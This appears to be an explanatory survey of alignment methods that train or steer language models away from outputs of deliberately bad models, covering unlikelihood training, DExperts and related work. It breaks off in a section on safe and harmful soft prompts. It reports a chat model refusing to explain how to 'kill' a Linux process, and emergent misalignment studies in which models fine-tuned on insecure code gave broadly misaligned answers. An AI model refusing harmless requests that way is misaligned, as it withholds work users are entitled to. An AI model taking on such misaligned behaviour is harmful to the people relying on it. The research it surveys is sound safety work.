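# Learning from deliberately bad models: undesirable outputs as a negative signal in alignment training

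## What a negative signal is and where bad models come from

A negative signal is information about what a language model should not do, which developers use to make that behaviour less likely. Toxic comments, wrong answers and insecure code can all provide this signal. Since about 2019, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, have often taken it from a bad model, meaning one made or chosen to be worse in a known way. They use the bad model's outputs, probabilities or weights to steer another model away from the same behaviour.

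Learning from bad examples is older than language models. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trace it to Patrick Winston. In his 1970 work on how programs learn concepts, Winston stressed the "near miss", an example that almost fits the concept but doesn't.

### From scores to probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice the unit is the token, a word or a piece of one. Given some text, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

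pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example using the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks a token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all four would not change them.

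### How training changes the probabilities

The logits depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on an example. For text prediction, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If "all" is correct, a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82, and a probability of 0.90 would give 0.11. The log-likelihood of a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities.

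Pretraining applies this loss to enormous amounts of web text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. To save memory, developers often freeze the original weights and train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that they can attach and remove. The adapter stores its change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, and a rank-8 adapter for it needs only 65,536.

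Reinforcement learning works without an answer to copy. The model generates answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grader is usually a second model that developers have trained on human comparisons between answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that such a grader is only a proxy for what people want, and that a model can drift into repeated text or nonsense while chasing its scores. The common safeguard is a reference model, a frozen copy of the model against which the algorithm measures change. The measure is the KL divergence between the new distribution P and the reference distribution Q:

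KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Training then maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

### What imitation leaves out

Fine-tuning on good answers trains a model to imitate them, but the loss contains no information about which other answers are bad. It multiplies the log-probability of every token except the correct one by zero. Other tokens lose some probability when the correct one gains, but the training step lowers each of their logits in proportion to the token's current probability, so an insult and a harmless synonym that start out equally likely have their logits lowered by the same amount.

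Training a model to imitate good answers can even make bad answers more likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small open model, OPT-350M, on the preferred replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people had picked the better of two replies. The rejected replies were not in the training data, but their log probability rose along with that of the preferred replies, and a rejected reply sometimes ended up more likely than the preferred one. Two replies to the same message tend to share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so training on one can also raise the probability of the other.

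Hamdan and Yuret measured what bad examples add. They trained two LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, an open model, on the same grade-school science questions from the ARC benchmark, one with correct answers and the other with wrong answers. To answer a new multiple-choice question, they scored each option by its log-likelihood under the correct-answer adapter minus its log-likelihood under the wrong-answer adapter. Training on correct answers alone raised accuracy from 60% to 66%, and subtracting the wrong-answer adapter's log-likelihood raised it to 81%.

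Most of the gain came from a few hundred examples. Going from 64 wrong answers to 128 raised accuracy by nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers raised it by less than one. The probabilities fit the account above, since training on correct answers had barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. Wrong answers that were nearly right, such as "salt water" for a compound, worked best, although wrong answers from an unrelated test still brought accuracy to 70%.

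The method ranks existing options, and Hamdan and Yuret note that it does not easily extend to writing text. Some of the gain may come from the style of the wrong options. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, accuracy rose from 83% to 96%. A language model wrote the test's wrong endings, so an adapter could do well by recognizing machine-written prose. Style would not explain the gain from unrelated text on ARC, however.

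*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, points out that an objective built from good examples alone has an upper bound, which keeps training stable. A plain penalty on bad answers has no such bound, because the log-likelihood of a bad answer can fall towards minus infinity. However, training only on good examples may leave little to learn from on hard problems, where good answers can be rare, and it rewards the model for staying close to whatever produced the data.

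### Four ways to get a bad model

The most direct way to make a bad model is to fine-tune it on bad data. In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) made a toxic model by fine-tuning on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. The choice of data determines fairly precisely how the model is bad, but someone has to collect and label the data.

Developers can prompt a model to behave badly without training it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences. It often added numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911. The researchers then removed the instruction and used the sequences to train another model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control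 Emergent Misalignment*, prompted GPT-4o for obvious and subtle versions of wrong answers in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. Many of the obvious ones were cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. A careless prompt can therefore produce a caricature of the behaviour that developers want to remove, and the ARC results suggest that caricatures are less effective as bad examples than near misses.

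A developer can also produce a bad model by rewarding errors. Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that gave high scores to inaccurate answers. The model generated the bad answers itself, so nobody had to write them, and the grader gave each a single score. Later versions became incoherent, so the researchers kept the last one under a set incoherence limit.

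The easiest option is to use an existing weaker model. Lambert describes how the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, built pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model from the same family with about a fiftieth of the parameters. However, a small model is worse at nearly everything, so the answers differ more in competence than in conduct.

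Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data can make it misbehave broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, and the share of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code rose from 0% to 20%. With the newer GPT-4.1, it reached about 50%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies from question to question. Emergent misalignment makes it harder to subtract a single habit, because a model trained to write insecure code may also have learned other bad behaviour.

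### Three places where the signal can enter

Developers can put the signal into the training loss. They may add a term that makes the trained model less likely to produce the bad model's outputs, or use a paired loss such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour a chosen answer over a rejected one. They can delete the bad model once training ends.

Bad models can also supply a negative signal through their weights. A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. If the fine-tuning made the model worse, subtracting this vector from the original weights may make it better. This requires no further training of the main model, but the two models' weights must have the same shape and, in practice, share a starting point, so a smaller model cannot be the source.

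The main model's weights can stay unchanged if the correction is applied during generation. Liu and colleagues run a toxic model alongside the main one and subtract a multiple of its logits at every token, as part of what they call a product of experts. An operator can adjust the multiple to change the strength of the correction without retraining. The toxic model can be much smaller than the main one, but every token requires a pass through each model.

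### Where the removed probability goes

However the negative signal is applied, the model's probabilities must still sum to one, so making one output less likely makes others more likely. For example, a model with a four-word vocabulary might continue "My neighbour is" with "stupid" at a probability of 0.50, "ugly" at 0.30, "kind" at 0.15 and "tall" at 0.05. A developer who objects to "stupid" lowers its logit by 1 and leaves the other logits alone. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, this divides the share of "stupid" by e, from 0.50 to 0.184. The four shares now add up to 0.684, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities. "Stupid" falls to 0.27, but "ugly" rises to 0.44. If the developer bans "stupid" outright, "ugly" rises to 0.60.

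| Next word | Original | Logit of "stupid" lowered by 1 | "Stupid" banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| ugly | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| kind | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| tall | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

"Ugly" is now the most likely word. The chance of an insult has fallen from 0.80 to 0.71, much less than the chance of "stupid" alone, and even banning "stupid" entirely leaves it at 0.60. The correction didn't specify which words should replace "stupid", so the freed probability went to the other three words in their old proportions. Real training is more complicated because every token depends on the same weights, so a change aimed at one word also affects others.

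A penalty on KL divergence does not direct the model toward better outputs. The middle column has a divergence of about 0.11 from the original distribution and the ban about 0.69, so the penalty would be larger for the ban. But of all the ways to lower the probability of "stupid" to 0.27, the split in the table has the smallest divergence. The penalty therefore keeps "ugly" more probable than "kind", as it was in the original model.

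The same applies to whole answers. *Rethinking DPO* (2025), a study of the role of rejected answers in DPO, observes that if training lowers the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers, the lost probability moves to answers outside the training data, which nobody has rated.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a position paper, treats this redistribution as a strength. It argues that a pretrained model already spreads probability sensibly over possible answers, so developers need only suppress the wrong ones and the remaining probability will concentrate on correct ones. It assumes that errors are discrete and can be listed, while good answers vary with context. Multiple-choice questions fit this assumption, and Hamdan and Yuret's results suggest that the model often already has the knowledge needed for the right answer. Insults fit much less well, because nobody can list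 them all. The argument depends on the quality of the model's next-best answers, which differs from task to task.

Strengthening the negative signal when a bad habit survives can cause overcorrection, which is damage from a signal that is too strong or too broad. For example, the model may refuse harmless requests or lose fluency. Lambert describes a chat model from 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, the ordinary term for stopping a program, saying that harming a process would be unethical. He warns against blaming the training method alone, since the developers' guidelines for the data and the instructions given to the deployed model also affect the balance between safety and usefulness.

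## Unlikelihood training: lowering the probability of unwanted words

Unlikelihood training adds a term to the ordinary training loss that penalizes the model for assigning probability to unwanted tokens. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to stop language models from repeating themselves. The negative examples come from the training text and the model's own flawed output, so the method needs no separate bad model.

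### The repetition problem

Language models in 2019 could write fluent sentences and then get stuck repeating themselves. When Welleck and colleagues gave their model the start of a passage about a song in several languages, it alternated between "Spanish" and "Italian" for a while, then repeated "Portuguese" until it reached the length limit. Repetition was worst with two common ways of choosing tokens, greedy search and beam search. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, while beam search keeps several partial texts and looks for the one with the highest total probability. Under greedy search, about 43% of the four-word sequences in the model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

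Random sampling hides much of this repetition. One version, nucleus sampling, draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability. With a share of 90%, it cut repeats to 1.5%. Welleck and colleagues objected that the underlying probabilities were still wrong. They blamed the usual loss, which puts little weight on which token ranks first and never trains the model on its own output. They did not rule out that the network's design or human language itself might also contribute.

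### The loss and its gradient

If the model gives an unwanted token a probability of p, the unlikelihood loss for that token is −log(1 − p). It is 2.30 at p = 0.9 and 0.01 at p = 0.01. The full loss at each position adds this penalty to the usual term for the correct token:

L = −log p(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over the unwanted tokens c, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

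The gradient shows how hard the penalty pushes. It is the rate at which the loss changes as a logit changes, and a training step moves the logit in the opposite direction. For the softmax function, the probability of a token changes with its own logit z at the rate p(1 − p). The derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), so the chain rule gives:

d[−log(1 − p)]/dz = 1/(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = p

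Gradient ascent is the more obvious way to penalise a token. It takes the usual loss, −log p, and trains the model to raise it, which is the same as minimising log p. The gradient is then:

d[log p]/dz = 1/p × p(1 − p) = 1 − p

| Probability of the unwanted token | Unlikelihood gradient, p | Gradient-ascent gradient, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The unlikelihood penalty pushes hardest when the model gives the token a high probability, and it weakens as that probability falls. Gradient ascent barely pushes on a token with probability 0.9, and its push grows towards a maximum of 1 as the probability approaches zero. It therefore keeps pushing when the token's probability is already near zero, which can cause catastrophic collapse, a rapid loss of the model's general ability. For any single token with probability p, the unlikelihood gradient is the gradient-ascent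 gradient multiplied by p/(1 − p) for every weight in the network, so the two methods push in the same direction with different strength.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, derive the same unlikelihood gradient for a penalty on wrong maths answers. They set α to only 0.0001 to keep training stable.

The penalty also raises the logits of all the other tokens, in proportion to their current probabilities. In the earlier example, where "stupid" had a probability of 0.50, a step of size 1 lowers its logit by 0.50 and raises those of "ugly", "kind" and "tall" by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. This makes "ugly" more likely relative to "kind". Only the usual loss can correct this, and only if the training text contains a better word at that point.

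### Choosing the unwanted tokens

In the token-level version, the unwanted tokens are those already in the passage, except the correct next one. If the training text reads "the cat sat on the mat", then at the last word the loss penalises "the", "cat", "sat" and "on". This requires no labels and almost no extra computation. It also discourages frequent words, since they nearly always appear earlier in the passage. Welleck and colleagues wanted this effect because their model overused frequent words.

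The token-level version trains the model only on human text, so it cannot correct loops that start when the model is writing by itself. For the sequence-level version, Welleck and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens of an article and had it write the next 100 by greedy search. They penalised only the tokens that belonged to a sequence that had already occurred. Generating text is slow, so they used this version for a short final stage of 1,500 updates, about half of which used the model's previous loss instead.

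### What the experiments found

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They measured repetition as the share of duplicate four-word sequences. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a text higher probability; lower perplexity on human text usually means a more fluent model. Crowdworkers compared pairs of continuations, both generated with beam search, and chose the more natural one.

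| Training | Repetition, greedy search | Repetition, beam search | Perplexity | Preferred to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 | – |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 | 57% |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 | 71% |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 | 82% |

Human text scored 0.6% on the same measure of repetition. The sequence-level penalty produced most of the reduction in repetition without raising perplexity. The 57% for the token-level penalty comes from only 30 judgements and could easily be due to chance.

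Ordinary training with beam search was also a weak baseline, since half of the four-word sequences it produced were repeats. Crowdworkers preferred the combined method to ordinary training with nucleus sampling in 59% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant. Language researchers preferred it in 30 of 36 comparisons.

The penalty raised perplexity more on GPT-2, which OpenAI had already pretrained. Sequence-level fine-tuning cut the model's repetition from 50.6% to 4.2%, but its perplexity was 18.49, compared with 15.82 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles.

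*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that repetition later became less severe as models grew and their fine-tuning data improved. It returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. Under greedy search, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers to competition maths problems, compared with 4% for the larger model that produced its training data. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) observes that these loops can consist of meaningful steps that are not caught by remedies for simple repeated phrases. For example, a penalty on identical four-word sequences would miss a model that keeps restating one argument in new words.

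### From repeated words to contradictions

The loss works for any token that somebody can identify as unwanted. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied it to chatbots in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They started from a model trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples. On a set of long answers to everyday questions, penalising repeated phrases cut repetition from 61.7% to 5.5%, and the answers shared more words with the human-written ones.

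Li and colleagues then turned to overused words. They weighted the penalty on each word by

β = p_model × log(p_model / p_human)

where the two probabilities are the word's share of the model's output and of human text. The more the model overuses a word, the larger its penalty. Before this training, the commonest words made up 49.1% of the model's output, compared with 40.0% of human text. At the highest strength, α = 1,000, they fell to 39.9%, but perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4 and overlap with human replies fell. Most of the freed probability went to moderately common words, which ended up overused themselves (33.9% against 30.0%), while the rarest words barely gained. A milder setting of α = 100 brought the commonest words down to 43.0% at a perplexity of 12.5.

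To reduce contradictions, Li and colleagues used pairs of sentences that people had labelled as consistent or contradictory. They trained the model on the consistent replies in the usual way and penalised every token of the contradictory ones. Before this training, the model assigned a neutral reply lower perplexity than a contradictory one only 18% of the time, probably because a contradiction tends to reuse the words of the sentence it contradicts. Training raised this to 78%, while perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. In longer conversations, the share rose from 37% to 70%. Both tests scored ready-made replies, so they do not measure how often the model contradicts itself when it writes freely.

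The penalties could depend on context. Unlikelihood training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had said they did not like running, and lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when the speaker had said they did. The model had seen both kinds of example, so it could learn when the sentence was wrong.

### Penalising ordinary words

Most negative examples have no such counterpart. The main weakness of unlikelihood training is that a token that is bad in one place is necessary in another, and a bad text consists mostly of harmless tokens. In human-written articles, 49% of words had already appeared in the preceding 128 words, so repeating a word is usually fine. The token-level loss does not penalise the word the author used, but it does penalise any other word from the preceding text that would have fitted equally well.

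Welleck and colleagues tested the effect of indiscriminate penalties by penalising random tokens in the model's own continuations instead of repeated ones. Penalising 10% of the tokens still cut repetition under greedy search from 42.9% to 25.3%, so part of the benefit came from lowering the probability of whatever the model generated. When they penalised 90%, repetition rose to 43.4% and the number of different words in the continuations halved.

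Later tests also found drawbacks. Lin, Han and Joty (2021), in *Straight to the Gradient*, report that the token-level penalty raised perplexity on Wikitext-103 from 13.2 to 16.1. They argue that, with α = 1, training starts to lower the probability of the correct token once an unwanted token's probability passes 0.5. Their argument assumes that training shrinks the gradient, but training follows the gradient's direction. Under the formula of Welleck and colleagues, it still raises the correct token's logit in this range, but it also raises the logit of every irrelevant token.

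Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* that several penalties applied at once can counteract each other. Suppose two unwanted tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. The penalty on the second token lowers its logit by 0.1, but the penalty on the first raises that same logit by 0.8 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.4. The second token becomes more likely, although the loss is supposed to suppress it.

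Jiang and colleagues therefore penalised only tokens from the most recent 60 positions, and they trained the model to rank each one below the correct token instead of lowering its probability in isolation. This leaves irrelevant tokens alone. On GPT-2 with greedy search, the method reduced repetition to 0.8%, compared with 14.4% for the combined unlikelihood method. Perplexity on long passages was about the same for both, but on 50-token passages the ranking loss did worse, with a perplexity of 64.0 against 27.4 for unlikelihood training.

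Chatbots that answer from a reference passage need an even narrower penalty. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*, found that seven models took between 61% and 82% of their words from the passage. People took 48%, so penalising every passage word would discourage many words that a good answer needs. At each step, Yang and colleagues penalised only the passage word to which the model gave the highest probability, provided it was not the correct word. The penalty's weight rose from 0 to 2 with the word's probability.

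*Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) addressed cases where nobody can say which tokens are at fault. It added a reinforcement learning reward that scored a whole continuation by how little it repeated. On a small GPT-2 using greedy search, repetition fell from 5.6% with the sequence-level penalty alone to 0.9% with the reward added, and perplexity improved slightly. The reward needs no list of bad tokens, but it applies equally to every token in the continuation, including the harmless ones.

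Recent work tries to find the few tokens that matter. In *Pivot-SD*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which fills in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right. In each answer, they picked the ten tokens whose choice most reduced the model's uncertainty about the remaining blanks. They raised the probability of these tokens if the answer was correct and applied the unlikelihood loss if it was wrong. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 75.1% to 79.5%. Accuracy was 74.4%, slightly lower than before training, when they applied the losses to all the blanks at the same steps, and 76.5% when they applied them to random tokens from those steps. These variants also changed which tokens the model learned from in correct answers, so the difference is not due to the penalty alone.

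A bad model can also help select which tokens to penalize. In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) prompt the model to reason badly and apply a bounded penalty only to tokens that become more likely under that prompt.

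## DExperts: steering away from a toxic model during generation

In unlikelihood training, a person or a rule must pick out the bad tokens. DExperts (Liu et al., 2021) instead identifies them during generation with a toxic language model that scores every possible next token in context.

### The product of experts

DExperts combines three models. The base model is the one that needs correcting. The anti-expert is a language model fine-tuned on toxic comments, and the expert is one fine-tuned on comments from the same dataset that no annotator had marked as toxic. At every step, the software combines their logits as follows:

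new logits = base logits + a × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

The number a sets the strength of the correction, and Liu and colleagues used a = 2 against toxicity. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the same rule also reads:

new probability ∝ base probability × (expert probability / anti-expert probability)ᵃ

The sign ∝ means that the results must still be divided by their total. The name "product of experts" comes from a 2002 paper by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In a product, one very low probability is enough to make a token unlikely, whereas in an average, one high probability is enough to keep it likely. The product is divided by the anti-expert's probability, so a high value counts against a token.

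The ratio is unreliable for rare tokens. Suppose the base model gives a nonsense token a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the expert gives it 100 times the probability that the anti-expert does. With a = 2, the rule multiplies the token's weight by 10,000, to 0.1, and nonsense starts to appear in the text. Liu and colleagues therefore apply nucleus sampling to the base model before the correction, keeping only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. This limits DExperts to continuations that were already likely, so it helps little if all of them are offensive.

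### Subtracting the toxic model alone

A developer who has only toxic examples can use the base model as its own expert. The rule then becomes:

new logits = (1 + a) × base logits − a × anti-expert logits

Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The next word might be "his", as in "his coat", or "her", which suggests violence. Neither word is offensive, so a list of banned words would not distinguish between them. The table applies the anti-expert-only rule with a = 2 to invented probabilities.

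| Next word | Base model | Toxic model | Base³ / toxic² | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| his | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.389 | 0.83 |
| her | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.178 | 0.11 |
| their | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.06 |

"Her" drops from 0.4 to 0.11. "Their" also becomes less likely, although the two models give it the same probability, because "his" now has a larger share of the total probability.

This form of the rule also makes text more predictable, even where the toxic model gives no information about which words to avoid. If the toxic model gave all three words the same probability, the rule would still cube the base probabilities and renormalize them, raising "his" to 0.66 and cutting "their" to 0.005.

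### The GPT-2 experiments

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. They generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings from the web. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. The toxicity probability below is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or higher. They measured perplexity with a larger GPT-2 model, and variety as the number of different three-token sequences relative to the length of the text.

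| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| Expert alone, no subtraction | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| Base model minus anti-expert | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| Base model with expert and anti-expert | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

Generating with the expert alone barely reduced toxicity, even though the expert was trained on about 1.4 million harmless comments. Subtracting the toxic model reduced toxicity much more, but it doubled perplexity and made the continuations more alike. Using both models reduced toxicity further and avoided most of the rise in perplexity and loss of diversity.

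The expert helps because toxic comments differ from other web text in more than their toxicity. For example, suppose the base model gives "lol" a probability of 0.02, while both comment models give it 0.08. The anti-expert-only rule divides its weight by 16, even though "lol" is just part of the ordinary style of online comments. With the expert included, the ratio of expert to anti-expert probability is 1, so "lol" keeps its weight. A good model that differs from the bad one only in the unwanted behaviour therefore limits the suppression of harmless text.

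The expert also steers generation toward the desired kind of text. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to get positive continuations for 2,500 openings that GPT-2 had continued negatively every time. They succeeded 36% of the time using one model trained on positive film reviews and another trained on negative ones, but only 4% of the time when they subtracted the negative model without using the positive one. Some of the difference may come from the weaker setting they used for subtraction alone (2 instead of 3.2), but moving away from negative text clearly did not reliably produce positive text.

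The improvement was smaller in human ratings than in classifier scores. Raters compared single continuations and judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, with equal fluency. Most single continuations are harmless with or without the correction, whereas the toxicity probability depends on the most toxic of 25. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) later had annotators rate toxicity from 1 to 5 in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*. GPT-2 averaged 1.66 and DExperts 1.25, while fluency fell from 3.86 to 3.71.

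With an expert and anti-expert of only 124 million parameters each, the toxicity probability was 0.118, slightly lower than with the large ones, but perplexity rose to 38. DExperts can also steer a model whose weights are private. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 Ada returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and adjusting the scores of those tokens cut the toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111. The models must share a vocabulary because DExperts combines their logits token by token.

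DExperts also needed little data. Liu and colleagues trained an expert and an anti-expert on about 650 comments each, which took around three minutes on one graphics processor. Steering with them reduced toxicity to about the level of GeDi, the strongest earlier method in their comparison. Larger datasets worked better, but a developer could use a small one to build an anti-expert for a particular community's idea of harmful language.

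These scores depend on the version of Perspective API that produced them. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the openings in RealToxicityPrompts and found that the number rated toxic had fallen from about 21,700 to 11,700 because the classifier had changed. They also rescored the output of six systems, including DExperts. Most kept their relative positions, so the comparisons in the table probably hold, but its figures aren't comparable with a newer method's score.

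### What detoxification removes along with toxicity

A toxic model learns whatever distinguishes the comments people marked as toxic, including the annotators' mistakes. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied the consequences on GPT-2 Medium in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They did not test DExperts but four other methods: further training on harmless text; choosing the least toxic of ten outputs; PPLM, which uses a classifier to adjust GPT-2's internal activations; and GeDi, which uses a smaller language model to reweight GPT-2's predictions.

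They measured perplexity on harmless tweets in African-American English, on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English, and on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity terms. A stronger correction widened the gap. GPT-2's perplexity on African-American English was already about three times as high as on white-aligned English, and at GeDi's strongest setting the ratio approached 400.

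Writing quality suffered in the same way. Crowdworkers compared continuations from the detoxified models with GPT-2's and found the detoxified ones worse when the opening was in African-American English. All four methods tended to change the subject. When judging which continuation stayed on topic, crowdworkers preferred GeDi's only half as often for these openings as for white-aligned ones.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many genuinely toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of these groups appear more often in toxic data. Liu and colleagues took their comments from the same public dataset, so DExperts probably has a similar bias. If the anti-expert gives "gay" twice the probability that the expert does in some harmless sentence, the rule with a = 2 cuts the word's weight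 to a quarter. A matched expert does not prevent this, because the difference between the two models comes from the labels.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar side effects with a model of 1.4 billion parameters. They tested PPLM, output filtering and training-data filtering, but again not DExperts. Their strictest data filter removed 78% of the training documents. It raised the model's loss on text about every ethnic group they examined, most of all Hispanic Americans, the group whose text the model trained on unfiltered data had predicted best.

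The classifier also became less reliable as the models became less toxic. After strong detoxification, human raters considered most of the continuations with very high toxicity scores harmless. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". A developer who keeps increasing the correction until the score reaches zero may therefore remove harmless mentions of minorities.

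Yang and colleagues tested DExperts for bias, but only on gender. They took 175 openings that mentioned a man or a woman and made a second version of each with the gender swapped. DExperts cut the toxicity probability on these openings from 71% to 20%. The difference in perplexity between the male and female versions grew from 5.5 to 6.3, while the difference in toxicity shrank from 20.6 to 20.0 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that DExperts amplifies social bias, but these small, mixed changes are weak evidence for that. Their experiment did not test the more serious concern about dialect.

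### Limiting the correction to suspicious tokens

One response to overcorrection is to adjust a token only if the bad model gives it more probability than the base model does. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) developed such a rule as part of a general system for writing combinations of models as formulas. In this system, DExperts is the base model plus a multiple of the expert minus the same multiple of the anti-expert. The paper shows that such a formula gives the distribution that minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences from the models in it, where a negative weight rewards distance from that model.

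The bad model here is the main model itself, instructed to be toxic. An earlier method, PREADD, subtracts 0.6 times this model's log-probabilities from those the main model gives without the instruction. The weights, 1 and −0.6, add up to 0.4, and the system divides by that total. The result is 2.5 times the main model's log-probabilities minus 1.5 times the toxic model's, which is the anti-expert-only rule with a = 1.5.

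Dekoninck and colleagues replaced the toxic model in this formula with a "union", which takes the higher of the toxic model's and the base model's probabilities for each token. Where the base probability is higher, the correction is zero and the token keeps its original weight. In the example above, only "her" is more likely under the toxic model. A union correction of the same strength, a = 2, gives "his" 0.64, "her" 0.23 and "their" 0.13. "His" remains five times as likely as "their", whereas the ordinary subtraction made it about fourteen times as likely.

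They tested the formulas on replies to 2,000 toxic messages from the online forum 4chan. With the model Pythia-12B, PREADD reduced the average toxicity score from 0.264 to 0.183 but raised perplexity from 22.9 to 32.4. The union version reduced toxicity to 0.170 and left perplexity unchanged. With Llama-2-13B, its replies were only slightly less toxic than PREADD's, and GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the two methods' replies about equally often. The union does not solve the problem of biased labels, because it still penalises a harmless identity term if the toxic model gives that term too much probability.

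### Opposite prompts in place of fine-tuned models

Prompting is an easy way to make a bad model, but a handwritten instruction may not bring out much of the behaviour that developers want to subtract. In *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore train the prompts. Their method, adversarial contrastive decoding, uses soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed into the model in place of an instruction's words. The model's weights stay fixed.

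One soft prompt makes the model refuse harmful requests and the other makes it comply. Zhang and colleagues trained both on 600 answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. For the safe prompt, they applied the usual loss to refusals of harmful requests and the unlikelihood loss to answers that complied. They also included ordinary answers to the harmless requests so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. During generation, the model runs once with each prompt, and the software subtracts a fraction of the harmful-prompt logits from the safe-prompt logits.

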